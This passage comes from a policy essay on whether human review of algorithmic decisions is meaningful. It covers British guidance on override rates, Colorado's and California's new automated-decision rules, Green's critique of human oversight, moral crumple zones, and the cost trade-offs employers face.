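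The Information Commissioner's Office asks for more measurement in its guidance than Article 22 or the AI Act does. It advises organizations to track how often reviewers accept and reject the software's output. If reviewers routinely agree and can't show that they assessed the cases, the regulator may treat their decisions as solely automated. A low override rate therefore prompts a closer look but doesn't prove that the decisions are solely automated. The regulator's audit toolkit also suggests the "mystery shopping" tests described earlier. The Dutch data-protection authority warns in its 2025 guidance that time pressure and poorly designed screens can undermine a review.

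### Colorado presumes that the score mattered

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares California's and Colorado's new rules on automated decisions, which both take effect on January 1, 2027. California's rules cover a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. A business can still take a decision outside the rules by adding a human reviewer, but only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

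Colorado's law applies whenever the software "materially influences" a decision about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance or public benefits. The output has to affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor. Under the rules that the state's attorney general adopted in November 2026, the state presumes such an influence if the software produces a score, rank or recommendation about a person and the decision-maker sees it before or while deciding. Staney quotes the adopted text in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026), a newsletter for recruiters. An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person deciding:

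- independently reviewed substantial information other than the software's output;
- had "the time reasonably necessary" to do so;
- had the authority and expertise to conduct their own review.

Evidence that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the output also helps.

Colorado's rules give the example of a hiring manager who studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The state still presumes that the scores mattered. The manager can probably rebut this by documenting the review, but couldn't after simply hiring the top name on a ranked list. This resembles the British regulator's comparison of two rejected job applicants, except that Colorado requires the employer to prove that its manager really reviewed the candidates.

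If the law covers a decision, a rejected applicant must receive an explanation within 30 days and can ask for a person to review the case. The employer has 45 days to finish the review, and AI may not assist in it. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, details what this review should involve. The reviewer should be someone other than the original decision-maker, and preferably not that person's subordinate. Management must not steer the reviewer or retaliate for an override, which would rule out a penalty like naviHealth's. The employer must keep a record of the reviewer's training, the evidence available, the timestamps, whether the reviewer overrode the output, and why.

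An example in the same draft shows how little a review may still involve. Software refuses a shopper a store credit card, and the shopper asks for human review. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly and that the credit score was below the cut-off, then confirms the refusal without looking at any other evidence about the shopper. This tests whether the software followed its rules, but not whether the rules gave the right answer. That might be reasonable for a store card, but it comes close to Cigna's check that a code was not on a list.

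Business groups wanted a narrower law. CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, asked the state to presume that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law if a person "retains full decision authority". This would again have given companies an advantage for adding a person to the process, since Cigna's medical directors also had full authority on paper. The state had invited comments on two standards for material influence. Both included a presumption, but one made it easier to rebut, according to Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, argued for a narrower presumption, asked for at least a year to comply, and objected that the state had published no quantitative estimate of the costs.

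PYMNTS reports in *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) that the adopted rules cover loan servicing and debt collection as well as lending. But the law may leave a gap, because the text published by the Colorado General Assembly excludes tools used only to summarize or organize information for human review of administrative processing. A summary that leaves out an applicant's best qualification could influence a manager as much as a low score, and the manager would be less likely to notice.

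It may be a while before anyone tests the rules. Staney reports that the rules were not yet final in early December, and that a court order in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI has paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies get 60 days to fix a violation.

### Which rules ask for measurements

| Rule or guidance | Time spent | Disagreement with the machine | Seeded errors |
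|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | No minimum | Overseers must be able to override | Not required |
| California's test | No minimum | Reviewers need authority to change the decision | Not required |
| Colorado's adopted test for influence | "Reasonably necessary" time | A decision against the output counts as evidence | Not required |
| Colorado's August draft, for reviews on request | Timestamps | A record of each override, with reasons | Not required |
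| British regulator's guidance and toolkit | No minimum | Organizations should track how often reviewers agree | Suggested |

None of these sets a minimum review time or a target override rate, and that is probably wise. Reviewers could wait out a fixed minimum without reading, and an override target would reward the reviewer in the first section who rejected 3% of files at random. Colorado runs a small risk of this kind by accepting decisions against the output as evidence, since an employer could arrange a few. A seeded-error test is harder to pass without looking at the files, but even Britain doesn't require one.

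### False security and the moral crumple zone

Green objects that a better legal definition of review may not help if people can't do the job. Some of the 41 policies Green surveyed only restrict decisions that software makes alone, some stress that the reviewer is free to disagree with the software, and others demand that human input be "meaningful". Green argues that all three assume people can supervise algorithms, an ability that research mostly fails to find. Requiring human oversight can therefore make a bad algorithm easier to adopt and shift the blame to the employee who checks it.

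In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist M.C. Elish compares the operator of a highly automated system to a car's crumple zone. The operator absorbs blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish also wrote, with Tim Hwang, of "liability sponges".

In 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona with a bicycle. The operator, who was supposed to watch the road and take over if needed, had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators blamed her inattention, but also criticized Uber for doing too little about operators' tendency to relax when the car drives itself. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She deserved some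 blame because she neglected a real duty, but Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly.

Human reviewers can also avoid blame, since Albright's study of Kentucky suggests that a recommendation protects the judge who follows it. Who gets blamed probably depends on who is easier to identify and punish, and a low-paid operator alone in a car is an easier target than a judge.

#### Institutional oversight

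Green proposes making *institutional oversight* the main safeguard on government algorithms, in place of human oversight of individual decisions. He doesn't want governments to ban algorithms altogether or to leave decisions to them. Under his proposal, an agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. It would then have to publish the justification and get democratic approval before using the algorithm.

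Michigan's unemployment agency would have had trouble at the proposal's first stage, because checking even ten of its program's fraud findings would have exposed the problem. In Australia, publication might have revealed the government lawyers' 2014 warning about income averaging. The proposal would also have forced Poland's labour ministry to define what made a profile correct.

However, approval before launch can't guarantee that a review will keep working. The testers who approved dangerous commands did worse as the session went on, and Kentucky's judges drifted back to their old habits within a few years. An agency would have to keep testing its reviewers, much as American laboratories must retest their software after a relevant change. Public approval also does little to protect unpopular groups. Voters might well support a program that promises to catch benefit cheats, and the people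 it falsely accuses would be a small minority.

### What review offers besides catching errors

Green's critics can reply that human reviewers are useful even if they catch few errors, because someone who loses a loan or a job can appeal to them, get reasons from them and hold them responsible.

The reply is strongest for appeals. A reviewer who handles an appeal usually has new evidence and a better reason to look closely. If wrong decisions are common among appeals, the earlier model of effort predicts closer attention, as it did when software picked out the doubtful cases. Appeals could get this attention even in an office where the first review has become nominal. Nick van Terheyden got his blood test paid for, though only on his second appeal. The weakness, as with insurance denials, is that few people appeal.

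Giving people reasons for a decision depends less on having a human reviewer. In SCHUFA's case the problem was that neither the lender nor the agency would explain the score, and a bank employee's signature didn't change that. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling entitles people to an explanation of the calculation without requiring anyone to have approved it. If an employee didn't make the judgement, a reason they write afterwards may even mislead.

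Responsibility is the most doubtful of the three, because a nominal reviewer often lacks the time or information to decide differently. In that case, the law would do better to hold responsible the manager who chose the software and set the workload, much as responsibility in a hospital laboratory rests with the director who approves its rules.

These are good arguments for letting people appeal to someone with real power and for making organizations explain themselves, but much weaker ones for having an employee approve every decision in advance.

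### Will stricter tests revive review?

A company that can no longer satisfy the law with nominal review has to start reviewing properly, admit that software decides, or produce better paperwork. In a hypothetical example, an employer in Colorado rejects 9,000 of its 10,000 applicants each year. To rebut the presumption for every applicant, its managers would have to study each application independently, which would take 2,500 hours at 15 minutes each. If the employer instead accepts that the law covers its decisions, it must explain each rejection and review the cases of people who ask. If 2% of rejected applicants ask and each review takes an hour, that is 180 hours. Not counting the time spent on explanations, reviewing everyone properly would take less time only if more than about 28% of rejected applicants asked for a review.

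An employer that cares only about cost would therefore let the software decide most cases and say so. Another might prefer a full review because it leads to better hires. A small employer with 40 applicants probably looks at them all anyway, so it only needs to keep notes.

Governments have also been making it easier to drop the reviewer. Britain now allows most solely automated decisions if the safeguards are in place. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed clarifying that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, which would help lenders who want to automate openly. After the SCHUFA ruling, the German government proposed a law that would have permitted credit scoring under certain conditions, but parliament didn't pass it before the 2025 election. Together these changes make automating openly more attractive than keeping a reviewer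 in name only, though they don't prove that stricter tests cause organizations to formally remove the reviewer.

This would be an improvement where the review was already nominal, because applicants would know that software was making the decision, and a company that could no longer point to its reviewers would have more reason to measure its software. But it would be a loss where reviewers still catch errors and can't easily prove it. The hotline staff in Allegheny County resisted many wrong scores, which we know only because researchers reconstructed what the scores should have been. An employer with equally good staff and poor records might fail Colorado's test and decide that their work wasn't worth paying for.

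Some companies can't drop the reviewer. Some state insurance laws, for example, require a doctor to decide on denials. An insurer in those states can respond to a stricter test only by giving its doctors more time, denying fewer claims on medical grounds, or documenting reviews more carefully. Documentation is the cheapest of these. A doctor can tick a box confirming that they considered the patient's history, and software can keep the file open for two minutes before it lets them sign. The timestamps would then look like those of a proper review whether or not one took place, and a regulator would need to plant a few wrong denials in the queue to see whether doctors caught them.
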